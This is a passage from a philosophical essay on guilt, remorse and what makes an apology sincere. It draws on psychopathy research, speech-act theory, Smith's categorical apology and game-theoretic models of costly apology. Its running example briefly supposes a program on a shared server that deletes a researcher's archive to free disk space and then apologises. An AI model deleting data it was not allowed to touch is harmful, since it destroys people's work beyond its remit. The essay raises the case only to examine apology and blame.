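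Larger reviews have found small differences. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found that psychopathy had correlations of 0.16 with moral decisions and 0.10 with moral reasoning. Larsen reads their analysis as leaving open the possibility that psychopaths make moral judgments just as other people do. This reading goes slightly too far, since both correlations were statistically significant, but they are far too small to support the popular view that psychopaths have no idea murder is wrong. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a more recent review of research on moral dilemmas, does report a robust link between psychopathy and weaker sensitivity to moral norms. It also describes a study suggesting that people high in psychopathy differ from others partly in what they believe society accepts and partly in what they accept themselves.

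The differences may be larger in what people choose to do than in what they judge acceptable. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* describes a study that asked 102 students whether the acts in a series of moral dilemmas were acceptable and whether they would do them. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to do harmful things for a greater benefit, but they were no more likely to call them acceptable. The result may not hold for offenders, since the study only asked students hypothetical questions.

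Baskin-Sommers and colleagues (2016) found a similar gap between feeling and choice. Their participants chose between two gambles and then saw what the other gamble would have paid. People who scored high on psychopathy felt at least as bad as others when they learned they had missed a better outcome, but they did not act to avoid regret in their next choices. The review *Counterfactual thinking in psychiatric and neurological diseases* also reports this finding.

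This regret was about lost winnings, which is different from guilt. A man who regrets choosing the wrong gamble may feel nothing about having robbed his neighbour. Still, the finding counts against the idea that psychopaths have no emotions, and it suggests a problem that the guilt condition ignores. Someone might feel bad about what he has done without this changing what he does next. If Colin were like this, he could feel awful about deleting Ruth's archive and still delete something else of hers the next day.

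### The dispute over blaming psychopaths

Suppose Colin scored 34 on Hare's psychopathy checklist and deleted the archive knowing how much Ruth valued it. Philosophers disagree about whether she could properly blame him.

Levy thinks a psychopath who hurts someone deserves much less blame than another person would. On Levy's view, the blame an act deserves depends on its content, which includes what the agent intended and which facts he treated as relevant. Levy compares the psychopath to an anthropologist who knows the rules of the community she is studying but doesn't think they bind her. If she breaks one, she is not defying morality, because she never saw the rule as a moral reason. Levy thinks a psychopath sees all rules against causing distress this way. He may know that he is causing distress and ignore it, but he does not see the distress as a special kind of reason against what he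 is doing.

Levy supports this with the example of a psychopath in a slaveholding society who doesn't bother to help hunt down an escaped slave. Nobody should condemn him for breaking the rule that he must help, because it isn't a genuine moral requirement. But Levy says the rule against hurting people looks no different to the psychopath, who has no more reason to obey it than the rule about slaves.

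Levy's other argument is about what it means to harm a person. People have plans that stretch over years, and harming them can interfere with the lives they are trying to lead. Levy thinks someone can grasp this only if he can vividly recall his own past and imagine his own future, an ability psychologists call mental time travel. Some psychopaths seem to be bad at it. Levy mentions a prisoner who planned careers in surgery, cooking, architecture and flying, though he was qualified for none of them. If Colin were like him, he might understand that Ruth would be upset without understanding what it meant to undo six years of her work.

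The evidence for this second argument is rather thin. Much of it comes from remarks by individual prisoners, and Levy acknowledges that one of the supporting studies did not focus on psychopaths. He also accepts that the argument may not cover psychopaths who have long, successful careers. His first argument applies more widely, but it depends on what psychopaths really believe about right and wrong, which is still unsettled.

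Neither of Levy's arguments relies on guilt. He agrees that full blame requires some understanding of what a wrong means to its victim, but he traces the failure of understanding to a lack of empathy and a poor sense of one's life over time. His arguments therefore don't support the premise that a wrongdoer can understand a wrong only through remorse. They would not excuse someone who had ordinary empathy and made ordinary plans but never felt guilty.

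In "The Trouble with Psychopaths", Gary Watson argues that psychopaths can act with real malice, so their cruelty is attributable to them. But he denies that they are accountable, because they cannot recognise other people's moral demands as having any authority. David Shoemaker similarly argues that we can judge psychopaths' characters, but that they are not suitable targets for angry blame, because they cannot take other people's interests and feelings seriously in the way that regard for others requires. Watson and Shoemaker would both let Ruth call Colin callous but deny that she can hold him accountable for it.

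Their conclusions fit the guilt condition, but they don't rest on the absence of guilt alone. Watson accepts that blame is out of place when its target cannot respond properly. On his account, psychopaths are disqualified because they do not recognise the demand, and their lack of guilt may simply follow from this.

Matthew Talbert rejects the idea that blame requires a target who can respond properly. According to Nerantzi, he argues that psychopaths commit themselves to rejecting moral reasons, and that this commitment is a blameworthy quality of will. Talbert draws on T. M. Scanlon's observation that a person who can't see why injuring someone should count against his act still holds that it doesn't count.

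Levy's anthropologist example puts some pressure on this view. Considering other people's distress and then dismissing it is different from never seeing how it could matter. A shark does not judge that a swimmer's pain is unimportant. But psychopaths are much less like sharks than the comparison suggests. Colin knows that Ruth thinks her work matters and could describe her reasons, but he acts on his own reasons instead. This seems to be enough to make the disregard his own and to give Ruth grounds to protest against it.

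Nerantzi explains that philosophers who follow Scanlon tend to see blame as a demand that a person justify his conduct, which requires only a general capacity to reason. Colin has that capacity. If Ruth demanded a justification and he told her, "I needed the space, and I didn't care about your recordings," he would be answering her, however badly. On this account, then, the premise that a proper response includes guilt is false.

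But Ruth already knew why he did it. If she also wanted him to see that he had wronged her, he has not done so, and a psychopath may be unable to. So one can agree with Talbert that psychopaths are blameworthy and still doubt that they are fully answerable. But this doubt would come mainly from their lack of moral concern, which is hard to separate from their lack of guilt. A better test would be someone who has moral concern but feels no guilt.

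### Acting well without guilt

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in "Guilt-Free Morality" (2009) that a person can have high moral standards and live up to them without being prone to serious guilt, and that some people do. This challenges the view that morality depends on guilt. *Rationalizing Indirect Guilt*, which discusses Harman's argument, lists several functions guilt might serve, such as motivating people to avoid wrongdoing, make amends and reconcile with those they have harmed. Harman's view implies that something else can serve these functions.

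Suppose Colin and Ruth have a colleague, Nadia, who never feels guilty. One evening she is in a hurry and deletes files she had promised to keep for a student. The next morning, before he has noticed, she tells him what she did. She says it was wrong, explains that she put her own convenience ahead of his work, and spends the week helping him rebuild what he lost. She is sad for him, and she changes how she handles files so that it won't happen again. But she doesn't reproach herself, and she sleeps well.

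It is hard to see what Nadia has failed to do. The student might find her calm a little strange, but unlike the cheerful wrongdoer who promises to do better and doesn't seem to mind, she cares about the student. Her case is also a problem for Portmore's claim that people cannot hold themselves accountable, or appreciate the significance of what they did, without feeling guilty. She confessed before anyone asked her to, and she understood the loss well enough to know which files to rebuild first.

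A defender of the guilt condition can reply that Nadia is capable of guilt but hasn't been in a situation that makes her feel it. Harman's claim is about how prone people are to feel guilt, while the condition is about whether they can feel it at all. Perhaps Nadia would feel terrible if she did something much worse, or if the student refused to speak to her. People who have never felt serious guilt may have been lucky. So even if many people resemble her, this would not prove that someone unable to feel guilt can answer for a wrong.

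The defender might also say that Nadia does feel remorse and only avoids the word. She is pained by what she did to the student, which is close to what Gaita meant by remorse. This reply keeps the condition by weakening it. If any sorrow about wronging someone counts as guilt, then guilt no longer needs to include self-reproach or the feeling that one deserves to suffer. But Carlsson and others relied on those features when they claimed that blameworthy people deserve to feel guilty.

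Nadia is invented, and it would be difficult to confirm that a real person had no capacity for guilt. Even so, the student seems to get a satisfactory answer from her whether or not she is capable of self-reproach. He cares that she takes his loss seriously and accepts that she was wrong to cause it. This suggests that the condition should require concern for the person wronged, which usually, but not always, takes the form of guilt.

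### Moral agency through concern for reasons

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett doubts that even this concern has to come from empathy. She notes that researchers describe both psychopaths and autistic people as lacking empathy, yet autistic people are not amoral, and many care intensely about doing the right thing. So the common explanation that psychopaths are amoral because they lack empathy can't be enough. Kennett thinks the difference is what she calls "reverence for reason". Roughly, an agent with this reverence wants to know what she has reason to do, and wants to act on it, even when other people's feelings baffle her. This view follows Kant, who grounded morality in reason, rather than Hume, who grounded it in sympathy.

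Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, argues that Kennett fails to distinguish two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is the ability to work out what someone else thinks or feels, and affective empathy is an emotional response to it. Psychopaths often have good cognitive empathy and poor affective empathy, while autistic people tend to have the opposite pattern. In one study Bollard describes, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. The autistic children were less likely to notice, but when they did, they responded emotionally and comforted their parents as often as the other children did.

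Another study found a similar result using photographs. Autistic participants were worse than others at saying what the people in the photographs were feeling, but once the researchers told them, their emotional reactions were about as strong as the other participants'. Bollard adopts the phrase "not understanding rather than not caring" from Jim Sinclair, who is himself autistic. She argues that autistic people's reverence for reason depends partly on the affective empathy they have kept.

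Bollard's objection seems right about the comparison. If autistic people respond to others' distress once they know about it, their example doesn't show that moral agency is possible without affective empathy. Kennett could still be right that some moral agents lack it, but she would need a different example. Autism also doesn't directly test the guilt condition, because autistic people can feel guilty.

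The autistic cases help explain what answering for a wrong involves. Bollard retells the story of Jerry, who at fourteen left his family during a day trip to a Mexican border town and walked ten miles back to their hotel. He told no one he was going, because it had not occurred to him that they would worry. They searched for him all day. If Jerry's parents had explained how frightened they had been, he could have taken this in, apologized and promised to warn them next time. He needed to care about how his act had affected them once he knew, but he did not need to know in advance, because telling him was part of the point of confronting him.

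Psychopathic Colin fails here, although he may be better than Jerry at predicting how other people will feel. Ruth can tell him what the archive meant to her, and he may understand all of it without treating it as a reason to regret what he did.

### Emotionless robots and psychopaths

Several writers have compared AI systems to psychopaths. In "Moral Appearances" (2010), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh considers robots that have no emotions and can only follow rules. He suggests that if morality depends on emotions, such robots would be "psychopathic" and dangerous. He thinks engineers might still build robots that learn to appear emotional and fully moral. He is not very troubled by this, because people also have to rely on appearances when they deal with one another.

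People judge remorse by appearances, but this does not show that appearances are all they want, because they normally take them as evidence of what the person feels. If Ruth found out that Colin had felt nothing when he apologised, and had only wanted his access back, she would reconsider her forgiveness. People are also usually more alarmed by a psychopath who imitates remorse convincingly than by one who doesn't try.

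The comparison also makes psychopaths and machines seem more alike than they are. Nerantzi defends a limited version of it, in which both can reason well about how to reach a goal but neither has moral emotions. She admits that the causes are quite different. Psychopaths are conscious human beings who could in principle have such emotions, while the AI agents she has in mind lack them because, as far as anyone can tell, they aren't conscious. She also calls both self-interested, which fits psychopaths much better, because by her own description these AI agents pursue goals that others have assigned to them and that they cannot reconsider. For example, the program on Ruth's server deleted her archive to free up disk space, but it probably didn't want the space for any purpose of its own.

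Even at his most callous, Colin has interests of his own. He wants to keep his job, he remembers agreeing to leave the archive alone, and he can be bored, angry or disappointed. If Ruth shuts him out, he loses something, and that alone may lead him to change his behaviour. The psychopaths Levy and Talbert disagree about also care about some things, though not about their victims. Talbert's case for blame requires an agent who holds that the victim's distress doesn't count. It is unclear whether the program holds any such view, so someone who agrees with Talbert about Colin can still doubt that Ruth has anyone to blame in the program's case.

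## What makes an apology more than words

The program sent Ruth the same three sentences as Colin did, so if it failed to apologise, the wording can't be the reason. We need to know what else it takes for someone who says "I am sorry" to apologise, and what it takes for him to mean it.

### Apologising as an act

Colin wrote "I deleted it", which is true because he had already deleted the archive. "I apologise" works differently, because nobody has apologised until they say it, or something like it. The philosopher Austin, in *How to Do Things with Words*, called such utterances performatives, and others include "I bet" and a bride's "I do". A performative isn't true or false, but it can go wrong, and Austin thought it could do so in two quite different ways.

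Sometimes the speaker fails to perform the act, which Austin called a misfire. If a passer-by smashes a bottle against a new ship and announces its name, he has not named the ship, because nobody chose him to do it. At other times the speaker performs the act but it is hollow, which Austin called an abuse. Someone who says "I promise" with no intention of keeping his word has still promised, so other people can complain when he breaks it.

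An insincere apology is what Austin called an abuse. If Colin wrote to Ruth only to get back into her files, he still apologised, and she can truthfully tell her colleagues that he did. But he used a procedure meant for people in a certain state of mind, and he wasn't in that state. Austin was vague about it. He wrote that the procedure may require "certain thoughts or feelings", and for "I apologize" he mentioned only that the speaker must be thinking something.

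Searle was more definite in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*. An illocutionary act is what a person does in saying something, such as stating, ordering or promising, and Searle sorted these acts mainly by their purpose. Colin's short message contains at least three kinds. He states what happened, expresses regret, and commits himself to trying to recover the recordings. Searle classed apologies, like thanks and congratulations, as expressives, whose purpose is to express a psychological state about something the speaker takes for granted. If I apologise for stepping on your toe, I am expressing regret that I stepped on it, not trying to inform you that I did.

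According to Searle, an apology expresses regret, and regret is also its sincerity condition, the state of mind a speaker must be in to mean what he says. An insincere speaker still expresses regret he doesn't have, much as a liar expresses a belief he doesn't hold. Because an apology expresses regret, it would be odd for Colin to write, "I apologise for deleting the archive, but I don't regret it."

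The program's message could therefore be defective in either of Austin's ways. If the program can apologise but had no regret, Ruth has received an insincere apology. If it is the wrong kind of speaker, its message misfired, and she has not received an apology at all. Austin distinguished a speaker or object of the wrong kind, as when someone appoints a horse as consul, from one that merely lacks the right position.

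### What a hollow apology costs the person who receives it

In at least one respect, Ruth would be better off with a hollow apology than with a void one. Colin has admitted in writing that he deleted the archive and that this was wrong. If he later tells the head of the group that the recordings were worthless anyway, Ruth can show people his message.

But she may also rely on it. She might give him access to her files again, or stop making her own backups because she thinks he has learned his lesson. Smith (2013), in *Just Apologies*, warns that people who read too much into an apology can be hurt further. His example is a violent husband who says he is sorry that his wife is upset but has no intention of changing. The wife may stay because of what he said. Even if nothing else goes wrong, a person who forgives because of a false apology has made a serious decision based on false information.

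Hollow apologies can still be effective. Smith describes a 2009 study by economists at Nottingham, in which customers with a grievance received either an electronic apology or an offer of money to withdraw their complaint. Of those who received the apology, 45% withdrew the complaint, compared with 23% of those offered money. Smith points out that the apologies came from people whose job was to apologise, so the customers should have seen through them. Perhaps some didn't, or perhaps they had so little at stake that a polite message was enough. Either way, people's behaviour after a minor commercial dispute is weak evidence of how Ruth would respond.

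### Nick Smith's categorical apology

The American philosopher Nick Smith thinks people are usually asking the wrong question when they argue about whether something was "a real apology". Apologies can convey many different things, and one apology may convey only some of them. *I Was Wrong* (Smith, 2008) describes a "categorical apology", which conveys all of the most important ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the strictest account of apology between individuals. Most apologies fall short of it, but Smith doesn't think this makes them worthless.

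*Guidelines for Evaluating Apologies and Remorse in Criminal Contexts* (Smith, 2017) gives the most complete short list, with thirteen elements for officials who have to decide whether an offender is remorseful. Colin's message does well on some and badly on others.

He starts with the facts, as Smith thinks he should. "You told me not to touch the archive and I deleted it" is much better than "I used poor judgment", because Ruth and Colin now have an agreed record of what happened. But he doesn't mention that he had promised to leave the archive alone, or that he deleted it because he wanted disk space. Smith expects an offender to explain his motives, including the unflattering ones.

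Colin also accepts blame when he says "That was wrong", which is the best part of his message by Smith's standards. Smith prefers "I was wrong" to "I am sorry" because someone can be sorry about an event he had nothing to do with. He also prefers "accepting blame" to "accepting responsibility" because a cleaner takes responsibility for other people's mess.

Colin says too little about the harm he did and the value he violated. Smith wants each harm named separately, so that nobody apologises for a small wrong and passes over a larger one. Colin broke his word to Ruth, destroyed six years of her work, and lost what the people she interviewed had told her. He mentions only the deletion, and he doesn't explain why it was wrong. If he thinks his mistake was to break the rules for using the server, he has not understood it, and he may do something similar when no rule applies.

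Smith's next requirement is categorical regret, which means the offender believes he made a mistake and wishes he could undo it. Someone who insists he made the best choice available does not have it, however sorry he is about the results. What the offender regrets also matters. Smith quotes a defendant who told a court that he regretted "getting in the situation that I got in". An appeal court concluded that he was sorry for what he had done to himself. Ruth can't tell from Colin's "I am sorry" whether he is thinking about her recordings or about eating lunch alone.

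Reform and redress take longer. Smith thinks an offender who gives a categorical apology must avoid repeating the offence for the rest of his life, so nobody can fully assess the apology on the day he makes it. If Colin wipes someone else's data two years later, Ruth will have reason to think his message meant less than she supposed. He has offered redress by promising to try to recover the recordings, but he has not yet provided it. Smith judges redress more by the effort involved than by the amount paid. A poor prisoner who earns a small sum for his victim may show more contrition than a rich one who writes a large cheque.

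Colin writes to Ruth herself, which matters to Smith because he thinks an offender should treat the victim as someone entitled to argue with him and judge him. Colin should also intend the apology to help her and to affirm the value he violated. He may hope to feel better or to get his access back, as long as these are not his main aims. Ruth can't read his intentions from the message, but she can look for evidence. For example, it would count in his favour if he had confessed before she found out, when he could still have blamed a technical fault.

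The program's message does as well as Colin's on every element that depends only on wording. Any difference must come from what lies behind the words, what happens afterwards, or who is speaking.

### Standing to apologise

Standing to apologise is the relation to a wrong that makes someone the right party to apologise for it. Smith explains standing through examples of people who lack it. A mother may tell the court that her daughter is very sorry, and her evidence may be useful, but she can't accept blame in her daughter's place. A lawyer can't feel guilt for a client or do the client's community service. An interpreter, by contrast, only helps the offender express an apology that is already hers.

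People can also lack standing to apologise because they didn't do what others accuse them of. An innocent defendant who refuses to apologise may strike a judge as remorseless and receive a harsher sentence for being honest. Smith also describes a street dealer charged with money laundering, who may have plenty to apologise for but had nothing to do with the laundering.

In Austin's terms, an apology from someone without the standing to give it is closer to a misfire than to an insincerity. Suppose the head of Ruth's research group is sincerely distressed about the archive and writes to apologise for its deletion. She still has not given Ruth the apology that Colin owes. She could properly apologise for a wrong of her own, such as giving Colin deletion rights that he didn't need. A company that apologises for its AI system may be in a similar position.

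Standing to apologize requires that the wrong be the speaker's own. The program deleted the archive, which seems to give it a better claim to standing than the head of the group has, but it has standing only if it is the sort of agent that can do wrong.

### Which parts people weigh most

Smith's list is a philosopher's ideal, and ordinary people may care about some parts much more than others. The legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt tested this by asking people whether they would accept a settlement offer in a legal dispute. Smith reports her results for people who received no apology, a partial apology that expressed sympathy, or a full apology that accepted responsibility.

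| Apology | Would accept | Would reject | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 43% | 5% |
| Partial | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Full | 73% | 13–14% | 13–14% |

A full apology raised acceptance of the offer by 21 percentage points. A partial apology led fewer people to accept the offer than no apology did, but fewer rejected it too, and 40% didn't know what to do. They may have been wondering why the other side had expressed only sympathy.

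Roy Lewicki, Beth Polin and Robert Lount separated the components further in "An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies" (2016). They ran two studies, with 333 and 422 participants. Participants imagined hiring for an accounting department. One applicant had filed a tax return in an earlier job that understated a client's income, and apologised using between one and six components. In the first study participants were told only which components the apology contained, and in the second they read the actual sentences.

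Apologies with more components were generally more effective. Acknowledging responsibility mattered most, followed by offering repair. Expressing regret, giving an explanation and declaring repentance came next, and asking for forgiveness mattered least.

These rankings fit Smith's emphasis on accepting blame. But the participants were judging a stranger as a possible employee, and he had done nothing to them, so they unsurprisingly cared little whether he asked for forgiveness. The studies also compared what apologisers said, and people can express regret without feeling it. The studies therefore can't show whether Ruth would mind if Colin felt nothing.

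### Whether an apology needs feeling

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a feeling of remorse among the usual requirements for an apology, along with acknowledging the act, recognising responsibility for it and intending not to repeat it. Smith thinks an offender should feel an appropriate amount of guilt and sorrow, and sympathy for the victim. He treats these feelings as one element among many, and warns officials not to be too impressed by tears, because a distraught offender may not have accepted blame.

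Helmreich (2015), in *The Apologetic Stance*, argues that apologising involves more than giving the victim true information about one's state of mind. In his opening case, Jack reveals a secret that Jill told him in confidence. When she confronts him with a series of questions, he agrees that he did it, that he meant to, that it was wrong, that he regrets it because it was wrong, and that he won't do it again. Jill now knows everything that a good apology would have told her, but Jack still hasn't apologised.

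Searle would say that Jack has only reported his regret, not expressed it. Helmreich replies with a dilemma. If regret is a feeling the speaker must have at the time, then a man who owes an apology and catches the other person leaving the office would have to stay silent if he didn't feel it in those few seconds, which is absurd because apologies ought to be prompt. If regret is just the view that one did wrong and should have acted otherwise, then expressing it is hardly different from asserting it, which Jack has already done.

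Helmreich also considers the idea that an apology is a pledge to reform, which would explain why Jill wants more than information. But people apologise to friends who are about to die and to strangers they will never meet again, and these apologies can be sincere and important even though the speaker will have no chance to treat the person better.

He himself thinks that to apologise is to take a stance. A person has a stance if he accepts a claim about what is valuable or what he owes, and is disposed to act on the claim because he accepts it. Colin takes the apologetic stance if he accepts that he owed it to Ruth not to delete her archive and that nothing he does now can fully make up for deleting it. By apologising, he also gives her the right to hold him to that stance. If he starts joking about the archive a month later, she can say, "I thought you apologised."

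Helmreich argues that repair can't be enough. If Colin simply paid someone to redo the interviews, he would be acting just as he would if he thought it acceptable to destroy Ruth's work and pay for it afterwards. To avoid treating her that way, he has to offer the repair as less than she is owed and ask her to accept it anyway.

Helmreich's dilemma about regret is less convincing. Emotions can last for years without being felt at every moment. A widow is still grieving while she works out her tax return, and her grief is more than a belief that her husband's death was bad, because she will feel it again that evening. Colin's regret could be similar, and he would then be sincere even if he felt nothing while typing, as long as he would feel regret at other times. So a defender of remorse can accept Helmreich's point about promptness and still require an ability to feel.

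Helmreich expects sincere apologisers to have feelings. He thinks that accepting a claim about what one owes involves valuing something, and that valuing involves desire. Someone who badly wants to undo what he can't undo will be frustrated and distressed. He concludes that emotion isn't one of the essential conditions of an apology, but that a human being "can hardly meet them unfeelingly". In a footnote he suggests that countries and corporations may be different.

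We can test these views on the unfeeling Colin from earlier, who admitted he was wrong and made amends at his own expense. If sincerity requires felt remorse, his apology was never sincere. On Smith's account, he meets nearly all the requirements but not the one for feeling, so he falls slightly short of an ideal that few people reach. On Helmreich's account, the verdict depends on his motive. He took the stance and kept to it if he acted because he had wronged Ruth and would have done the same had nobody found out, but he never took it if he was protecting his job.

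Helmreich's verdict seems the best of the three. Colin's reasons for acting matter a great deal to whether he meant his apology, and it would be strange to call it hollow after he had honoured it for years at his own expense. The opposite case also supports this verdict, since someone who weeps over the archive for an evening, then does nothing and never mentions it again, has given Ruth very little.

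But the unfeeling Colin has to be careful about what he says. If he writes "I feel terrible about this", he is lying to Ruth, however well he behaves afterwards. "I am sorry" is harder to assess, because Ruth will probably take it to mean that he is pained by what he did, and she may be comforted to think he shares some of her distress. He can't honestly give her that comfort. He could write, and mean, "I was wrong, I owe you more than I can repay, and I'm going to spend my weekends on the recovery", though it would be an unusually cold apology.

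To mean an apology, a speaker without feelings would have to accept that it owed something to the person it wronged and keep acting on that, not just say the words. On this view, an agent could mean an apology even if it could not feel guilt.

### Apology and forgiveness

If Colin means his apology, Ruth has a new reason to forgive him, though he can't undo the deletion. In "Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness" (2001), Pamela Hieronymi argued that a past wrong which nobody has disowned makes the claim that it is acceptable to treat the victim in this way. The claim is a threat to the victim, and her resentment is a protest against it. When the wrongdoer sincerely apologises, he withdraws the claim, and she has less to protest against. Ruth can then give up her resentment while still believing that the deletion was wrong, that Colin was to blame, and that her work mattered.

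Helmreich agrees that a wrong has a meaning of this kind but thinks it lies in how the wrongdoer behaves. In his example, a man arrives half an hour late and assures his friend that he thinks her time is more valuable than his own. She may well believe him, but she was complaining that he had acted as though her time didn't matter, and his opinion doesn't change that. Likewise, if Colin went on chatting to Ruth as before, he would be treating the deletion as acceptable, whatever he privately thought. He has to change how he treats her, starting by apologising.

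The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in "Apologies" (2008) that wrongdoers show their victims too little respect, and make up for it by showing them extra when they apologize. As Helmreich describes it, the offender humbles himself and transfers some power to the victim. Helmreich objects that many wrongs don't involve looking down on someone. He imagines a student who promises his teacher blunt criticism of her manuscript but admires her too much to point out an obvious mistake. The student has let her down, but she doesn't need more humility from him.

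This objection doesn't affect the idea that the apologiser gives the victim power. Helmreich also thinks that only Ruth can release Colin from what he owes her, and that he must ask for this in a way that leaves her free to refuse. If he wrote, "I've apologised, so please restore my access by Friday", he would be treating the apology as if it entitled him to what he asked for. The same reasoning suggests that an apology can't by itself oblige anyone to forgive. If it could, people could wrong each other knowing that they only had to apologise to be forgiven, and many of them would find that easy.

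Helmreich separates how the wrongdoer should ask for forgiveness from how the victim should answer, and thinks the victim often ought to forgive, even though the wrongdoer may not treat forgiveness as his due. If Colin had called Ruth by the wrong name at a party and apologised, she would be petty to hold it against him. But she lost six years of work, so she can reasonably accept that his apology is sincere and still keep him out of her files, and if he meant it, he will put up with that.

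## Why a believable apology has to cost something

Ruth may be ready to forgive Colin if he means his apology, but she can't see whether he does. If three sentences are enough to win back her trust, a colleague who plans to delete more of her files next month has as much reason to write them as one who is horrified by what he did. Once she realises this, she can no longer tell from the sentences which kind of colleague she has. Economists and biologists call this a signalling problem. Their usual solution is a signal that requires a sacrifice honest senders will make and dishonest ones won't.

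### Guilt as a commitment

The economist Robert Frank applied this idea to emotions in *Passions within Reason* (1988). Suppose Ruth wants someone to share a server with, and whoever she picks will sometimes be able to delete her files without getting caught. A purely selfish partner would delete them whenever he gained by it. Someone prone to guilt would hold back, because he would feel terrible even if nobody found out. He misses some opportunities, but he is a much better partner, and Ruth will choose him if she can recognise this. His guilt works as a commitment device, because it binds him to behave well later, when he might be tempted not to.

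This only works if guilt is hard to fake, since otherwise selfish people would imitate it. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, note that people give some weight to signs of guilt when deciding whether to forgive. But guilt, unlike some emotions, has no standard facial expression or posture. So Colin's face would give Ruth some evidence of guilt, and his written message gives her less. She can also look at what he is willing to give up.

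### A worked example

The standard way to study this is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate. Suppose that in each round Ruth and Colin each either leave the other's files alone (cooperating) or delete some to make room for their own (defecting). The table gives Colin's points first.

| | Ruth cooperates | Ruth defects |
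|---|---|---|
| Colin cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Colin defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose they play many rounds. If Colin defects and doesn't apologise, they both defect from then on and each earn 1 point a round. If he apologises, he loses *c* points, and Ruth always forgives him and cooperates again.

If Colin defects and apologises in every round, he earns 5 − *c* points a round, compared with 3 for cooperating. If apologising loses him no points, he gets the full 5 and Ruth gets nothing. He is better off cooperating only if *c* is more than 2.

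Now suppose Colin is honest but slips once, perhaps by typing the wrong folder name, and expects ten more rounds with Ruth. He will earn 3 points a round if he apologises and 1 if he doesn't. Apologising therefore gains him 10 × (3 − 1) = 20 points, so he should be willing to give up anything less than that to do it. If an apology requires giving up between 2 and 20 points, apologising for an honest mistake is worthwhile, but making a habit of defecting and apologising is not.

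The lower limit depends on what the exploiter would do otherwise. If he is going to defect in every round anyway, he gets only 1 point when he doesn't apologise, because both players defect. He will therefore apologise whenever *c* is below 4. The upper limit depends on how long the relationship will last. If Colin expects only one more round, an apology saves him just 2 points, so no value of *c* in this game will separate the honest from the dishonest.

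Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, give a more general version, in which an apology of cost *a* is believable if

*b*ₑ < *a* < *b*꜀ × *w*/(1 − *w*)

Here *b*ₑ is the gain from one act of exploitation, *b*꜀ is a cooperative partner's gain from each later round, and *w* is the chance of another round. The expected number of further rounds is *w*/(1 − *w*), so *w* is about 0.91 when ten more rounds are expected.

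The worked example leaves out a lot. It assumes that Ruth can see how many points Colin gives up, that both kinds of Colin value points equally, and that later points are worth as much as present ones. The points he gives up also go to no one. If they went to Ruth, she would need at least 3 to be as well off as if he had cooperated.

The least realistic assumption is that Ruth forgives every time. If she forgives only once, a Colin who keeps defecting over eleven rounds gets 5 points twice and then 1 point nine times, for a total of 19, compared with 33 for cooperating throughout. He now does worse by exploiting her, even if he loses no points by apologizing. Ohtsubo and Watanabe describe a similar explanation of why female monkeys can use low-effort grunts to show that they are peaceful. A monkey that grunts and then attacks won't be believed again. So the cost of an apology can come later,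 as lost trust if the apology proves false. But this works only if Ruth finds out about the next deletion and Colin still wants her trust when she does.

### Models of guilt and apology

In the worked example, Colin decides by calculation. Evolutionary models instead give each player a fixed strategy and let the strategies that earn more points become more common. Researchers can use them to test whether a strategy of giving up points after wronging another player could survive among selfish strategies.

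Rosenstock and O'Connor use a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, in which players do the opposite of what they intended 1% of the time. "Guilt-prone" players cooperate, give up some of their payoff to apologise if they defect by accident, and forgive others who apologise. They defect for the rest of the encounter if a partner defects without a successful apology. "Fakers" always defect and always apologise, and each fake apology succeeds with probability *p*. Other players always cooperate or always defect, and some versions also include "grim triggers", who cooperate until a partner defects and then never cooperate again.

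In simulations, cost and the ability to detect fakes can substitute for each other. When encounters averaged twenty rounds, guilt-proneness was most likely to take over at a cost of 0.4 if fakes succeeded 95% of the time, and at 0.2 if they succeeded 90% of the time. When fakes were easier to spot than that, any cost made guilt-proneness less likely to spread, because it mostly hurt the honest.

These costs are surprisingly low. If every fake apology succeeded, a faker would earn 3 points a round before the cost of apologizing, against 2 for mutual cooperation, so the cost would have to be more than 1 point to make faking worse. But a faker who is believed 95% of the time gets away with it for only about ten of the twenty rounds. Ruth can therefore accept an apology that costs Colin fairly little, if she has even a small chance of detecting a fake each time. Her chance is smaller with a program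 that can produce a flawless apology on request.

Guilt doesn't always prevail in this model, because a population in which everyone defects is also stable. The outcome depends heavily on how many players of each kind there are at the start. Rosenstock and O'Connor also assume that the same players both apologise and forgive, without explaining how the two habits came to go together.

Players can also agree in advance to cooperate. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, studied what happens when someone breaks such an agreement, sometimes by mistake. Players who didn't apologise owed compensation, and an apology gave the other player a benefit. Without apologies, players tended to take revenge by defecting in the remaining rounds, but agreements could survive even frequent mistakes if apologies were costly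 enough. The psychologist McCullough (2015), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, draws a lesson for contracts. A fine settles the breach but gives the parties little reason to carry on together, and a small "apology payment" on top might provide one.

*Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017) builds guilt into the players. Each player has a counter that goes up by 1 after a wrong. When the counter reaches a threshold, the player gives up some of its payoff to bring it down, by apologising or by punishing itself. The partner gains nothing from this. In the main results, players either feel guilty after every defection or never do. Some guilty players then start cooperating, while others take the loss and keep defecting.

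When players felt guilty regardless of what their partners did, guilt died out. They lost points for their own defections, began to cooperate, and lost out to partners who felt no guilt. Guilt could spread only when players felt it towards partners who had cooperated or who also showed guilt. Even then, the size of the penalty mattered. A player gained 1 point by defecting instead of cooperating. When guilt took away 0.5 points, players who felt guilty and kept defecting did better than those who reformed. When it took away 10, guilty players lost so much that players without guilt took over. Those who reformed did well when the penalty was 1.1 points, just above the gain from defecting.

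In these two versions, every player could meet every other. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) compared this arrangement with networks in which players met only their neighbours. Its model also lowered players' payoffs when they checked whether a partner felt guilty. "Social" guilt required this check, unlike "non-social" guilt.

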